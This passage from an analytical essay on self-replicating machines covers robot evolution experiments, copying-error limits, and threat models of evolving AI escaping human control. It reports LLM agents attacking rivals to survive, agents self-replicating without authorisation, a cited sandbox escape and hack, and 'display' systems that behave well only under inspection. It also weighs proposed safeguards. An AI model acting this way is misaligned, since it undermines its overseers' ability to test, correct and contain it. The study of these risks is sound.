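| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
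| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

The results are mixed, although Masumori and Ikegami call them the first empirical evidence for genuine survival instincts in such agents. Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of the trials with normal wording. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and both walked into the poison every time. An agent that refused to enter the poison may not have been protecting itself, since it could have reasoned that it would die before collecting the treasure.

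The samples were also very small. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition. With six trials, GPT-4o's drop from 83.3% to 16.7% would mean five attacks fell to one. Fisher's exact test gives about an 8% chance of a gap at least that large if the wording made no difference.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned this behaviour from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. That is plausible, and it makes "survival instinct" a doubtful name for the behaviour. A model trained to continue text may produce what a person in a story about starvation would do, even if nothing in the model favours its own persistence. The instructions encouraged such a story by mentioning death and killing, and also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings".

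GPT-4o attacked less when the "game" sentence was added to its prompt. Masumori and Ikegami argue that it was treating the situation as a game, so its usual attacks may reflect a real instinct. But the energy rules were the same in both versions, and a survival instinct should respond to those rules. A large change from one added sentence fits the idea that the model was following the kind of story the prompt suggested. However, Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour in preliminary trials when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording, so the result does not depend on that phrase.

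A stronger test would describe the same world in neutral terms, with a counter instead of energy and removal instead of death. If the agents still protected their counters even when this made them worse at their task, imitation of survival stories would be a less convincing explanation.

The behaviour only partly meets the conditions for an emergent strategy. Nobody told the agents to survive, although the instructions listed attack as an option and explained what an agent would gain from it. Some models responded to danger or scarcity. But the behaviour doesn't meet the second condition, because Masumori and Ikegami describe no heritable differences among agents using the same model. An agent that survived longer could leave more copies, but the copies had the same model and general instructions. If selection produced the models' survival reasoning, it acted on the people whose writing the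 models learned from.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on tasks that included keeping a service running under threat of termination. They report that over half tended to copy themselves uncontrollably under operational pressure.

### How much is known about physical machines

No physical robot that copies itself has yet evolved a survival strategy, but none has been capable of it. The seal, the Cornell tower and similar robots did not pass on their own programs, and Griffith's strings of tiles passed on only a pattern. Their lack of survival strategies is therefore not evidence that more capable machines would lack them.

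Each of these substitutes for self-replicating robots lacks something important. Programs in Tierra and Avida copy themselves and inherit changes, but they have no bodies to build or maintain. Bredeche's robots have bodies that do not reproduce. Language-model agents can plan and communicate, but they did not evolve in Masumori and Ikegami's world.

Some of the results probably depend little on these differences. Parasitism requires only that one machine can use another's equipment. A machine can pass a test by behaving differently during it, as long as the test detectably differs from ordinary life. Physical machines could meet both requirements, though they would also need heritable variation. How soon such strategies would appear is much harder to predict.

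About 375 programs filled Tierra's memory, and each needed 813 instructions to make another copy, so one generation took about 300,000 instructions. Parasites typically began to appear within a few million instructions, or roughly ten generations. As a rough comparison, if 375 factories each copied themselves once a year, ten generations would take a decade.

That figure is probably much too short for real factories. Tierra's copying process changed about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the 80-instruction copies contained a new error. Ray had also designed the language so that altered programs would often still work, and a single changed bit was enough to start a line of parasites. A factory that checked its instructions would pass on far fewer errors. Those errors would be more likely to stop a furnace or misplace a part than to produce a new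 strategy, and each failed copy could waste months of energy and tonnes of material.

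## Does copying natural evolution work as a way to build these machines?

Evolution works by producing many variants and losing most of them, which is expensive when each variant is a factory. Whether copying evolution still makes sense depends on what an engineer wants to copy. One option is to copy its results, such as legs like a dog's or wings like a bird's. Another is to use its method as a design tool, selecting designs by a score that people have set. The most ambitious option is to release machines that copy themselves with variation and let them evolve on their own, as Taylor and Dorin's evo-replicators would.

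### The case for each approach

Copying evolution's results is attractive because animals are already tested designs. They are also efficient: according to the University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species*, a robot needs 10 to 100 times as much energy as an animal to do the same thing. A self-replicating machine that closed part of that gap would have more energy left to build copies of itself. But an animal's leg depends on muscle, tendon and skin that grow and heal, and the machine would have to manufacture a substitute for each. It can be better to copy the principle and change the form. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, note that aeroplanes use the same principles as birds but have fixed wings.

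Wyder and colleagues argue for imitating nature's methods. They think copying only its results, as robot dogs and humanoid robots do, is ultimately limiting. Life builds millions of species from only about 20 amino acids, so a small set of simple modules might also lead to machines that no person would have thought of. However, the method they have in mind is growth from standard parts, and their own robots did not evolve, so their argument supports modular bodies more directly than it supports evolution.

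In *The Next Evolution*, the concluding chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin argue for letting machines evolve because designers can't anticipate every situation a machine will meet in the real world. They suggest starting with a much simpler replicator and letting natural selection test each feature in the place where the machine has to work. This approach can work, since life began very simply and eventually produced cells that contain something like von Neumann's design.

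This is a strong argument that machines need to adapt, but a weaker one that they need to evolve, because a machine can also adapt by learning during its lifetime, as Taylor and Dorin acknowledge. They also warn that anyone who starts with something very simple might wait a very long time for useful behaviour, and they think large physical evo-replicators are the kind people are least likely to build soon.

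### Evolving bodies in simulation

Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns evolution as a design tool. In 1994 Karl Sims presented simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers evolved together. Each creature was made of blocks connected by joints. The description of each block included its own control circuit, so a mutation that repeated a limb also repeated the limb's circuit.

Sims typically used 300 creatures and scored them on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other places. After 50 to 100 generations, some creatures swam with flippers or wriggled like water snakes, while others hopped or moved like inchworms. A run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 different creatures in roughly three hours on 32 processors. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) credits this work with showing how strongly form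 and behaviour depend on each other.

The creatures also scored well in ways Sims did not want. A tall creature could reach a high speed just by falling over, so he let each one settle on the ground before its test began. If an error in the simulated physics created energy from nothing, the winning designs were likely to use it.

Lipson and Pollack turned such designs into physical robots. The robots consisted of bars, motors that changed the length of bars, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. The population started as 200 empty designs. Each mutation added, removed or altered a few components, and a design's score was the distance it travelled in a fixed time. Typically, nothing moved for several tens of generations, because movement required a neural network with a changing output connected to a motor. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations and tested about 100,000 designs.

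A 3D printer then made the bodies of three winners in 12 to 22 hours each. People snapped in the motors, and all three robots crawled. Lipson and Pollack called the whole system "a primitive replicating robot", but it did not meet Taylor and Dorin's definition because it could not make another printer, motor or computer.

Implicit selection also affected this experiment. When many processors ran tests at the same time, simple machines finished their tests sooner and so reproduced sooner. This biased the population towards simplicity, although the score did not reward it.

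### The mother robot

Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, tested physical robots instead of simulated ones. They programmed a robot arm, the "mother", to build small robots by gluing together cubes, some motorised and some plain wood. Each small robot had one to five genes, each specifying one building step: how to turn the unfinished robot, which cube to pick up, where to glue it and how its motor should move. The arm carried the finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it crawled in a few seconds.

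The team copied the best robots' descriptions unchanged into the next generation and created the rest by mutating one parent's description or combining two. It ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, or 500 robots in all. The table gives the average speed of the three fastest robots in the first and last generations.

| Experiment | First generation | Last generation | Gain |
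|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 1.6 cm/s | 2.9 cm/s | 81% |
| Carpet | 1.3 cm/s | 2.9 cm/s | 123% |
| Carpet, fixed motor settings | 3.1 cm/s | 6.2 cm/s | 100% |
| Soft foam | 2.8 cm/s | 6.7 cm/s | 139% |
| Soft foam, with human help | 5.0 cm/s | 7.2 cm/s | 44% |

Speed at least doubled in three of the five experiments. The last one started from designs that had done well earlier, which explains its high initial speed and smaller gain. In the third experiment, the motor settings could not evolve, which shows that changes to the body alone can double the speed.

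People took every robot apart and cleaned off the glue, although the University of Cambridge describes the process as free of human intervention. In the last experiment, a person also steadied robots that would otherwise have fallen over during assembly. The cubes came with motors, batteries and microcontrollers already inside.

Neither the mother robot nor its children copied themselves. In von Neumann's terms, selection improved a product, D, but did not act on the constructor, copier or controller. The experiment is good evidence that evolution can improve physical designs, but it did not test whether self-reproducing machines could improve in the same way.

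The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British and Dutch universities, aimed to evolve more elaborate bodies. A 3D printer makes a skeleton from an evolved design, and a robot arm attaches ready-made "organs" such as wheels, sensors and a small computer. The project planned to run evolution in simulation and in hardware side by side, so that a simulated robot and a physical one could have offspring together. The organs are vitamin parts, so these robots also depend on people for the hardest parts to make.

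### How many robots can evolution afford to test?

The University of Cambridge says that the mother robot took about ten minutes to design, build and test each child. Working without a break, one such builder could make

6 per hour × 24 hours × 365 days = 52,560 robots a year

At that rate, the 500 robots took about three and a half days of work. The 100,000 designs that Lipson and Pollack tested in simulation would have taken 1.9 years.

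Bacteria multiply far faster than the mother robot can build robots. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion cells. If the population doubles in 20 minutes, about half a billion of those cells are new, and the mother robot would need about 9,500 years to build that many robots. In one experiment, however, it doubled the speed of its robots with only 100 designs. Early improvements can take few trials if people choose sensible parts and measure exactly the quality they want.

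Building more mother robots would increase the number of designs tested at once, but each generation would still have to finish before the next could start. Lipson and Pollack's runs typically lasted at least 300 generations and produced crawling machines with only about 20 components. If a self-replicating factory took a year to copy itself, 300 generations would take 300 years, however many factories there were.

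### The reality gap

Simulation avoids this delay but introduces the *reality gap*, the loss of performance when a design evolved in simulation becomes a physical robot. Lipson and Pollack measured this gap for their three robots. Wyder and colleagues made a similar comparison for their magnetic bars, which had not evolved.

| Robot | In simulation | In reality | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
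| Tetrahedron (Lipson and Pollack) | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | nearly 100% |
| Arrow (Lipson and Pollack) | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher (Lipson and Pollack) | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |
| Single bar (Wyder and colleagues) | 0.355 body lengths per cycle | 0.207 | 58% |
| Triangle (Wyder and colleagues) | 0.338 | 0.057 | 17% |
| Tetrahedron (Wyder and colleagues) | 0.327 | 0.267 | 82% |
| Tetrahedron with stick (Wyder and colleagues) | 0.387 | 0.198 | 51% |

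In both experiments, the robots lost speed mainly because they gripped the ground differently than in simulation. The change in ranking matters more than the lost speed, because an evolutionary program that relied on either simulation would have favoured the wrong robot. Lipson and Pollack's tetrahedron travelled the shortest distance in simulation and the longest in reality. Wyder and colleagues' tetrahedron also came last in simulation, but it covered the most ground per cycle in reality.

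Selection can widen the gap between simulated and real performance, especially when many designs are tested. Suppose all designs are equally good, but each simulated score is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve. The winner is then the design whose score is too high by the largest amount. On average, that error is about 2.5 standard deviations of the scoring error with 100 designs, and about 4.4 with 100,000.

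Researchers have several ways to narrow the gap:

- *Simulate only movements that are easy to predict.* Lipson and Pollack used slow movements in which the robot is balanced at every moment. Their physical robots moved by the same mechanical principles as the simulated ones, even where the distances did not match.
- *Vary the simulated conditions.* If friction, weight and motor strength change from one test to the next, a design that depends on one exact value scores badly. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) reports that robust training and better models of motors have helped to get controllers working on physical four-legged robots.
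- *Correct the simulator.* Nitschke and Howard (2021), in *AutoFac*, propose a factory that would design robots in simulation, send them out to explore, and use their sensor data to update the simulation before designing the next generation. Nobody has built such a factory.
- *Build only the finalists.* Brodbeck and colleagues suggest using simulation to choose promising candidates for physical tests. Building the best 100 of 100,000 simulated designs would take about 17 hours at the mother robot's pace. But if the simulation ranks designs wrongly, the best one may not be among the finalists.

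These remedies have mostly helped robots that walk or crawl. A simulator for a self-replicating factory would also have to predict how soil breaks up, how molten material behaves and how quickly tools wear out. An error in any of these predictions could cause a useless design to be ranked first.

### Faster ways to search for designs

Mutation is a slow way to improve a design because it makes changes at random. If a controller has 1,000 adjustable numbers, testing a mutant shows only whether one combination of changes helped. A *gradient* shows how a small change to each of the 1,000 numbers would affect the score, so a program can adjust them all in the direction that should raise it.

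In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025), Strgar and Kriegman used this approach to train a single controller for a wide variety of randomly generated bodies. Training took 56 minutes. Simulated robots with new bodies of the same general kind then covered an average of 70% of the distance to a light. An evolutionary program can use such a controller to test a new body without first training a controller for it. Evolution is still useful for adding or removing limbs, because a gradient cannot guide such sudden changes.

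Language models offer another alternative to blind mutation, since they can draw on what people have written about engineering. *RoboMoRe* (2025) uses a language model to revise both the robot's body and the reward, the score used to train its controller. The paper criticises earlier methods for keeping the reward fixed while the body changes. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) turns records of past searches into reusable design skills, which a language model can apply to a new kind of robot without retraining.

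None of this resembles natural evolution very closely. *The Next Evolution* points out that engineers can use mechanisms that no species has, such as mutations aimed at a goal. They can also let offspring inherit what their parents' controllers have learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance.

Such inheritance helps most when the offspring resembles its parents. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* found that the benefit shrank as the difference between their bodies grew, presumably because a controller trained for one body works best in a similar one. The inheritance seems to have little effect on which bodies evolve. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* found only marginal differences in eight bodily traits with and without it. Learning itself had a larger effect in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, where robots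 that could learn during their lifetimes tended to evolve more limbs and greater symmetry than those that could not.

Gradients and language models are therefore alternatives to evolution as a design tool, though they often replace only part of it. They still need a score to judge designs by, so they are no substitute for machines that evolve on their own. Most of this research also concerns movement, whereas a self-replicating machine would spend much of its time handling material. *Co-design is powerful and not free* describes the joint design of bodies and controllers for handling objects as still at an early stage.

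### How many copying errors are too many?

When machines evolve on their own, selection cannot preserve a good description of the machine if copying introduces too many errors. This limit, called the *error threshold*, applies whatever search method designers use. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked it out for self-copying molecules in 1971, and the same reasoning applies to machines.

Suppose the best description in a population has *L* symbols, and each symbol has a probability *u* of changing when a machine copies it. The probability that a copy contains no errors is

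(1 − *u*)^*L* ≈ e^(−*uL*)

Machines with this description leave *s* times as many offspring as machines with a damaged one. For simplicity, assume that every error does damage and that no later error repairs it. For each offspring that a damaged machine leaves, an intact machine leaves *s*, of which *s* × e^(−*uL*) are also intact. The good description survives only if this number is greater than 1:

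*s* × e^(−*uL*) > 1, which means *L* < ln(*s*) ÷ *u*

If *s* is 2 and *u* is one in a billion, selection can preserve a description of up to about 690 million symbols. At half that length, about 41% of the population carries the intact description. Above the maximum length, damaged copies accumulate until the intact description disappears, even though the machines that carry it still leave twice as many offspring as the others.

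A larger advantage raises the limit only slightly, because the formula uses the logarithm of *s*. A thousandfold advantage raises it only tenfold, to 6.9 billion symbols, while an advantage of 1% lowers it to about 10 million. Copying errors can therefore erase small improvements in a long description while selection still preserves its essential parts.

For the NASA lunar factory's estimated 272 billion bits, *u* would have to be below about one in 390 billion if *s* is 2 and every bit matters. Digital copying can achieve this. Suppose a machine copies each bit three times, with a one-in-ten-million chance of error each time, and keeps the value that at least two copies share. The result is wrong only if two or more copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × (1/10,000,000)², or 3 in 100 trillion. Only about one in 120 copies of the whole description would then contain a wrong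 bit.

### Why too few errors also stop evolution

Such accurate copying would almost bring evolution to a halt. The average number of useful new variants per generation is roughly

*N* × *u* × *L* × *b*

where *N* is the number of offspring and *b* is the share of errors that turn out to be useful. Suppose 1,000 factories each make one copy a year with the accuracy just described. About eight changes a year would enter the population. If one change in a million is useful, a useful one would appear about every 120,000 years.

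Bacteria also copy accurately, but they are so numerous that useful errors still occur often. If a bacterium has five million symbols and an error rate of one in a billion per symbol, only one new cell in 200 carries an error. But a population that produces half a billion new cells every 20 minutes also produces about 2.5 million errors in that time. If one error in a million is useful, as before, two or three of those errors would be useful.

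The factories could not solve this by copying less carefully. If *s* is 2, the error threshold allows an average of at most 0.69 errors per copy. At that limit, a thousand copies a year would contain about 690 errors, and a useful error would still appear only about once in 1,400 years. About half of all copies would be faulty.

The value of *b* is an assumption, and it may be much higher if engineers design the description so that a random change usually produces a working machine. The mother robot's genes were partly designed this way, because each one specified a complete building step. Even so, about 19% of mutations to one-gene robots and 55% of mutations to three-gene robots produced a design that failed the computer's check. These failures are partly due to the arm's own limits, but they suggest that the share of random changes that are harmful can rise quickly as a machine gets more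 complicated.

### Why artificial evolution tends to stall

Even with a steady supply of useful variants, the machines may stop evolving new kinds of adaptation. Life on Earth has kept producing them for billions of years, a pattern called *open-ended evolution*, but artificial systems tend to improve for a time and then level off. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which may all be partly right.

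One problem is that a task can leave no room for further improvement. Barricelli's groups of numbers could improve at a single board game, and *The Next Evolution* points out that a group that mastered it had no other way to get better. Any fixed score can create this problem, including the distance a robot crawls in a few seconds.

A population can also become too uniform while there is still room to improve. In the mother robot's first four experiments, one body shape took over within several generations. In the fifth, new successful shapes were still appearing in the last generation. Human help may have contributed, because a person steadied the unfinished robots and so made more shapes possible, but the team had also increased the mutation rate and passed on only the single best robot unchanged.

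Some methods are designed to preserve variety. Lipson and Pollack found that lineages stayed further apart when a new machine replaced a similar one. Other programs keep the best example of each type of design, even if it scores worse than other types. *LACE-CRAFT* mentions a method that protects new bodies from selection until their controllers have had time to adapt. Without such protection, a promising body may disappear because its controller still suits its parent's body.

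The machine that builds the robots can limit their variety too. Brodbeck and colleagues generated 1.25 million random descriptions and simulated which bodies their robot arm could make. They expressed variety as the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse. With all the arm's limits in place, this number was 8.9. Ignoring the need for balance during assembly raised it to 23.2, and also ignoring the limits on weight, reach and gluing raised it to 35.6. A self-replicating factory would have a similar problem, since its offspring could contain only parts that its furnaces and tools can make.

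The language in which the description is written may also limit what can evolve. In Barricelli's and Penrose's systems, fixed rules determine what each pattern does. Von Neumann's description also specifies the constructor that interprets it, so a mutation could in principle change how the machine reads its instructions. Later generations could then evolve a better language for building complicated machines.

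Finally, the surroundings may not put enough pressure on the machines to change. The cybernetics researcher Gordon Pask suggested that machines in an ecosystem would put this pressure on each other, as hosts and parasites did in Tierra. But competition doesn't necessarily favour greater complexity, and Tierra's programs often did well by shrinking. Nitschke and Howard would instead have their factory keep finding new tasks that contribute to a mission people have set. This might keep the robots evolving, but only within the range the factory can build.

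The machines could evolve in the most ways if their builder could make new kinds of part and the language of their description could change. But these features would also make the seed harder to build and easier to damage. Von Neumann's design has both in principle, but Taylor and Dorin see little evidence that it could evolve much further. They suggest starting with something between a very simple replicator and a full von Neumann machine, but nobody yet knows which starting design would keep evolving.

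## Could they evolve out of human control, and what safeguards are proposed?

A population of machines that did keep evolving might stop doing what its builders wanted. The argument for expecting this takes four steps:

- The machines copy themselves.
- The copies vary, and their offspring inherit the differences.
- Because of these differences, some variants persist and multiply better than others.
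- The variants that persist best therefore become common, whether or not they serve people.

This can happen without any machine being intelligent or hostile. But which traits help a variant persist depends on who controls copying. Farmers decide which cows breed, so giving plenty of milk helps a line of cattle persist. If people decide which machines copy themselves, being useful to people helps a line of machines persist in the same way. People lose control only if machines can copy themselves without permission, or can get permission by appearing more useful or less harmful than they are.

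### How much of this is true today?

| | Robots that assemble copies | Self-copying programs | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they copy themselves? | Yes, from ready-made parts | Yes | In some tests, but people do most of the copying |
| Do offspring inherit differences? | Only simple patterns, in tiles and blocks | Yes, in Tierra, Avida and some computer viruses | Yes, mostly changes that people make |
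| Who decides which ones multiply? | People | Nobody in Tierra; attackers and defenders for viruses | Mostly people |

Robots are the furthest from meeting the premises, because the seal and similar machines do not pass on changes in their instructions. Software met all the premises decades ago, but Tierra's programs could not leave their simulated computer. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to AI that reproduces in the wild, and notes that some mutate their own code to evade antivirus software.

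AI systems are harder to classify. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and another in which they did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. The same three researchers were more cautious a few months earlier. Their April 2026 paper described known agents as incapable of full self-replication and noted that people still maintain them, according to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (The Brighter Side of News).

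Both statements can be true. A program that copies itself to another computer still needs a processor, a power supply and a network that people built. The program has some information closure, but no matter or energy closure. Exact copying adds no variation, so it does not start evolution by itself.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In an April paper in PNAS, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels introduced the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They contrast two scenarios in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints in *Evolvable AI*. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

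Current AI research mostly fits the breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News gives several of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve a language model's written instructions through repeated variation and selection. Another system, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. For the ecosystem scenario, the paper relies on simulated worlds such as Tierra, with its parasites and hyper-parasites.

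Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding will stay under control, mainly because of the traits that people select. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders of animals and plants have selected traits unrelated to human control. Bigger grain, for example, does not help wheat escape from a farm. The same source says that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. A system would not need superior intelligence to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

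They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes their idea that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. This would make accurate copying less reassuring as a safeguard for robots. Accurate copying makes useful random errors extremely rare, but a factory whose controller could rewrite the description on purpose could change without them.

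### Domesticated or feral?

*The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, argues against a similar warning by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. According to its abstract, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. People may select AI systems for docility and obedience, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish machines.

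The argument depends on who controls reproduction. According to Human Progress, an animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals mate, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard. Boudry considers today's AI fully domesticated, and he argued this against "Evolvable AI" in a letter PNAS published in July 2026.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores in two sets of programming tests that people chose. He is right that people choose the tests, but that does not guarantee the result they intend. Charles Ofria also chose the test in Avida, and programs evolved that stopped copying themselves while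 he was testing them.

Boudry also denies that greater ability makes a system harder to control, and gives the example of chess computers, which far surpass the best human players but show no sign of trying to escape. This is good evidence that skill alone does not create a drive for self-preservation. It is weaker evidence about agents that can write code and obtain computing power, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

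The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people can modify and copy a model. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this resembles an ecosystem, since different users may select for popularity, evasion of filters or the ability to attack. Boudry compares it to the many farmers and dog owners who bred animals without a central plan. On his view, an AI system bred by criminals is dangerous because of what the criminals want. But someone who breeds a program to evade filters also gives it an ability that would help it survive if it escaped.

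In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that people will have to judge complicated AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, but a million machines that each do one task a day would show it about once a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that relying on outward behaviour carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for machines that multiply quickly, because a dog breeder usually has time to notice a bad trait before it spreads widely.

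Deception is the hardest point to settle. Müller and colleagues argue that it gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because the success of the deception does not affect their future copies. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively. Yet retraining can only remove deception that somebody detects. If a company tests several variants and releases the one that looks safest, a variant that behaves better during tests is more likely to be released, whatever causes it to behave that way.

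A reader of Boudry's post objected that the boundary between domesticated and feral had already collapsed, citing an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The reader saw this as a form of self-preservation and replication. The incident shows that AI systems can escape supervision without evolving to do so, but it was not ferality in Boudry's sense, which requires variants that reproduce independently.

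Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He thinks they would be hard to eradicate but unlikely to win permanently, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and antivirus software has held viruses in check for decades. This reasoning applies poorly to robots that live on soil and sunlight, because they would not need people the way a parasite needs its host. The April paper, as reported by The Brighter Side of News, offers a closer parallel in the cyanobacteria whose oxygen made much of the Earth hostile to earlier organisms.

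### Would domestication last if the machines fed themselves?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when people can penalise AI systems that do not serve them. The model includes four heritable types of system. *Self-directed* systems pursue their own ends, *compliant* systems serve people, *display* systems merely appear to serve people when somebody evaluates them, and *escape* systems replicate through channels that people do not control. Strong enough control can favour compliant systems even when serving people puts them at a disadvantage, but it can also favour display or escape systems.

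A simple example shows how. Suppose serving people takes up time and energy, so a compliant machine makes 90 copies for every 100 that a self-directed one makes. If inspectors catch more than 10% of self-directed machines and prevent them from copying themselves, compliance wins. Now suppose a display type appears that fools every inspector and makes 98 copies. Starting at one display machine for every million compliant ones, it catches up after about 160 generations, because

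(98 ÷ 90)¹⁶² ≈ 1,000,000

If the inspections stop, self-directed machines that start just as rare catch up with compliant ones in about 130 generations. That is 130 years for factories that take a year to copy themselves, but less than six days for programs that copy themselves every hour. Domestication in heavy machinery could therefore last long after human control ends, but it would still gradually disappear as long as serving people puts machines at a reproductive disadvantage.

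Another of Boudry's readers gave a reason to expect tameness to last longer. Feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from dogs that people bred. Machines would likewise start with the traits their designers gave them. Whether they keep those traits depends on how much variation arises and how much the traits hinder survival and replication.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* also considers a case in which people reward useful machines without controlling how they reproduce. In the example, compliance would not become less common if people's rewards allowed compliant machines to make at least ten more copies. A colony that needed chips from Earth would have good reason to keep its customers happy. This incentive weakens as a machine approaches full closure, because a machine that finds its own energy, refines its own metal and makes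 its own chips has little to gain from people.

### Approving each copy, or building them all in one place

Early writers about self-reproducing machines gave little thought to controlling them. According to *The Next Evolution*, only Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", seriously considered the idea that people might control robots' reproduction. Samuel Butler and the scientist J. D. Bernal thought people could probably control it only if they stopped developing technology.

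The most direct safeguard is to require a person's approval for each copy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend requiring such approval before AI systems deploy or host themselves. A factory's assembly line could have a lock that opens only with a code from its owners, who would first inspect the parent and its plans.

Inspectors would have difficulty keeping up with the number of new factories. If one factory becomes two after a year and the number keeps doubling every year, 524,288 new factories will need approval in the twentieth year. An inspector who spent a week on each could approve about 50 a year, so the work would require more than 10,000 inspectors. With fewer, either growth slows or the inspections become superficial. Inspectors can also miss a machine that behaves well only while they are watching.

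A lock that the factory builds for itself has another weakness, because its design is part of the description and an error there could produce a factory whose lock is always open. Neither that factory nor its descendants would have to wait for approval.

In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) foresaw an "Evolution of Things", in which physical objects evolve as well as digital ones. Eiben and colleagues have proposed concentrating the reproduction of evolving robots in one place, where people can watch it and shut it down. Robots in the field would then have no equipment for making copies. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project has a similar arrangement, since its robots cannot reproduce without the project's 3D printer and assembly arm.

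This safeguard works only while there is one site. If the robots can build a second, they are copying the site as well as themselves, and closing the original no longer stops them. A single site also produces robots at a fixed rate, so the population grows linearly. People may still select for something they did not intend. If the site copies whichever robots bring back the most metal, robots that steal metal from others will do well.

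### Withholding parts or instructions

Designers can also leave the machines dependent on vitamin parts, such as chips, that only people can make. Fixed yearly shipments would keep the colony's growth linear. Stopping the shipments would halt growth, and if the chips last at most five years and there is no stockpile, the whole colony would stop within five years.

But scarcity would favor machines that need fewer of these parts. A variant that needed half as many could make twice as many copies from the same supply. Others might take chips from broken machines, or from working ones. The magnetic bars built by Wyder and colleagues can already grow by absorbing parts of other robots, though a person controls them. A machine might also find a substitute for chips. Alex Ellery has tried to design vacuum tubes that could replace them, which would help a lunar factory become self-sufficient but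 would also remove this safeguard.

A related safeguard, the *broadcast architecture*, stores no building instructions in the machine. In von Neumann's terms, the machine keeps its constructor but carries no description. People control a transmitter that sends each building step by radio, and all construction stops when the signal does. Since every machine receives the same instructions, an accident to one machine cannot change the plan its offspring follow.

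A machine could defeat this safeguard by recording the broadcast. The description of NASA's lunar factory, estimated at 272 billion bits, would take about three days to receive at a million bits per second. It would fit on a modern memory card, so the safeguard requires strict limits on memory. A machine that used Ellery's magnetic rings would need about 27 tonnes of them to store the same recording, which would be much harder to hide.

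The transmitter also creates risks, because an attacker could send false instructions and a mistake in the real ones would reach every machine at once. Some changes could also pass from parent to offspring without any instructions. For example, a worn tool could make a slightly worse tool, which could then make another inferior one.

In Čapek's play, someone burns the only copy of the formula for making robots, but the existing robots still kill almost everyone. Stopping reproduction does not stop the machines that already exist, so a colony would also need a shutdown mechanism.

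### Copy limits and checked descriptions

A copy limit works like a countdown. If the seed may make two copies, and each descendant may do the same for ten generations, the total cannot exceed

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,047 machines

The limit fails if an error breaks the counter and the offspring inherit the fault. Selection then strongly favours the faulty line, because it keeps multiplying after all the others have stopped. If such an error occurs once in a million copies, the chance of at least one is about 0.2% over 10 generations. Over 20 generations, the machines make about 2.1 million copies, and the chance is about 88%.

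A second, independent counter would help greatly. A machine with one broken counter would still have to stop when the other ran out, so it would gain no advantage. Over 20 generations, the chance that some line lost both would be less than one in a thousand. This assumes that no single fault can disable both counters and that no machine can redesign itself to leave them out.

*Checked descriptions* address random errors more directly. A machine calculates a short number, the check value, from the whole description and compares it with the correct value before it builds anything. If even one bit has changed, the two values will almost certainly differ, and the machine discards the copy. For a good 128-bit check, the chance that a random corruption produces the correct value is

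1 ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 in 10³⁹

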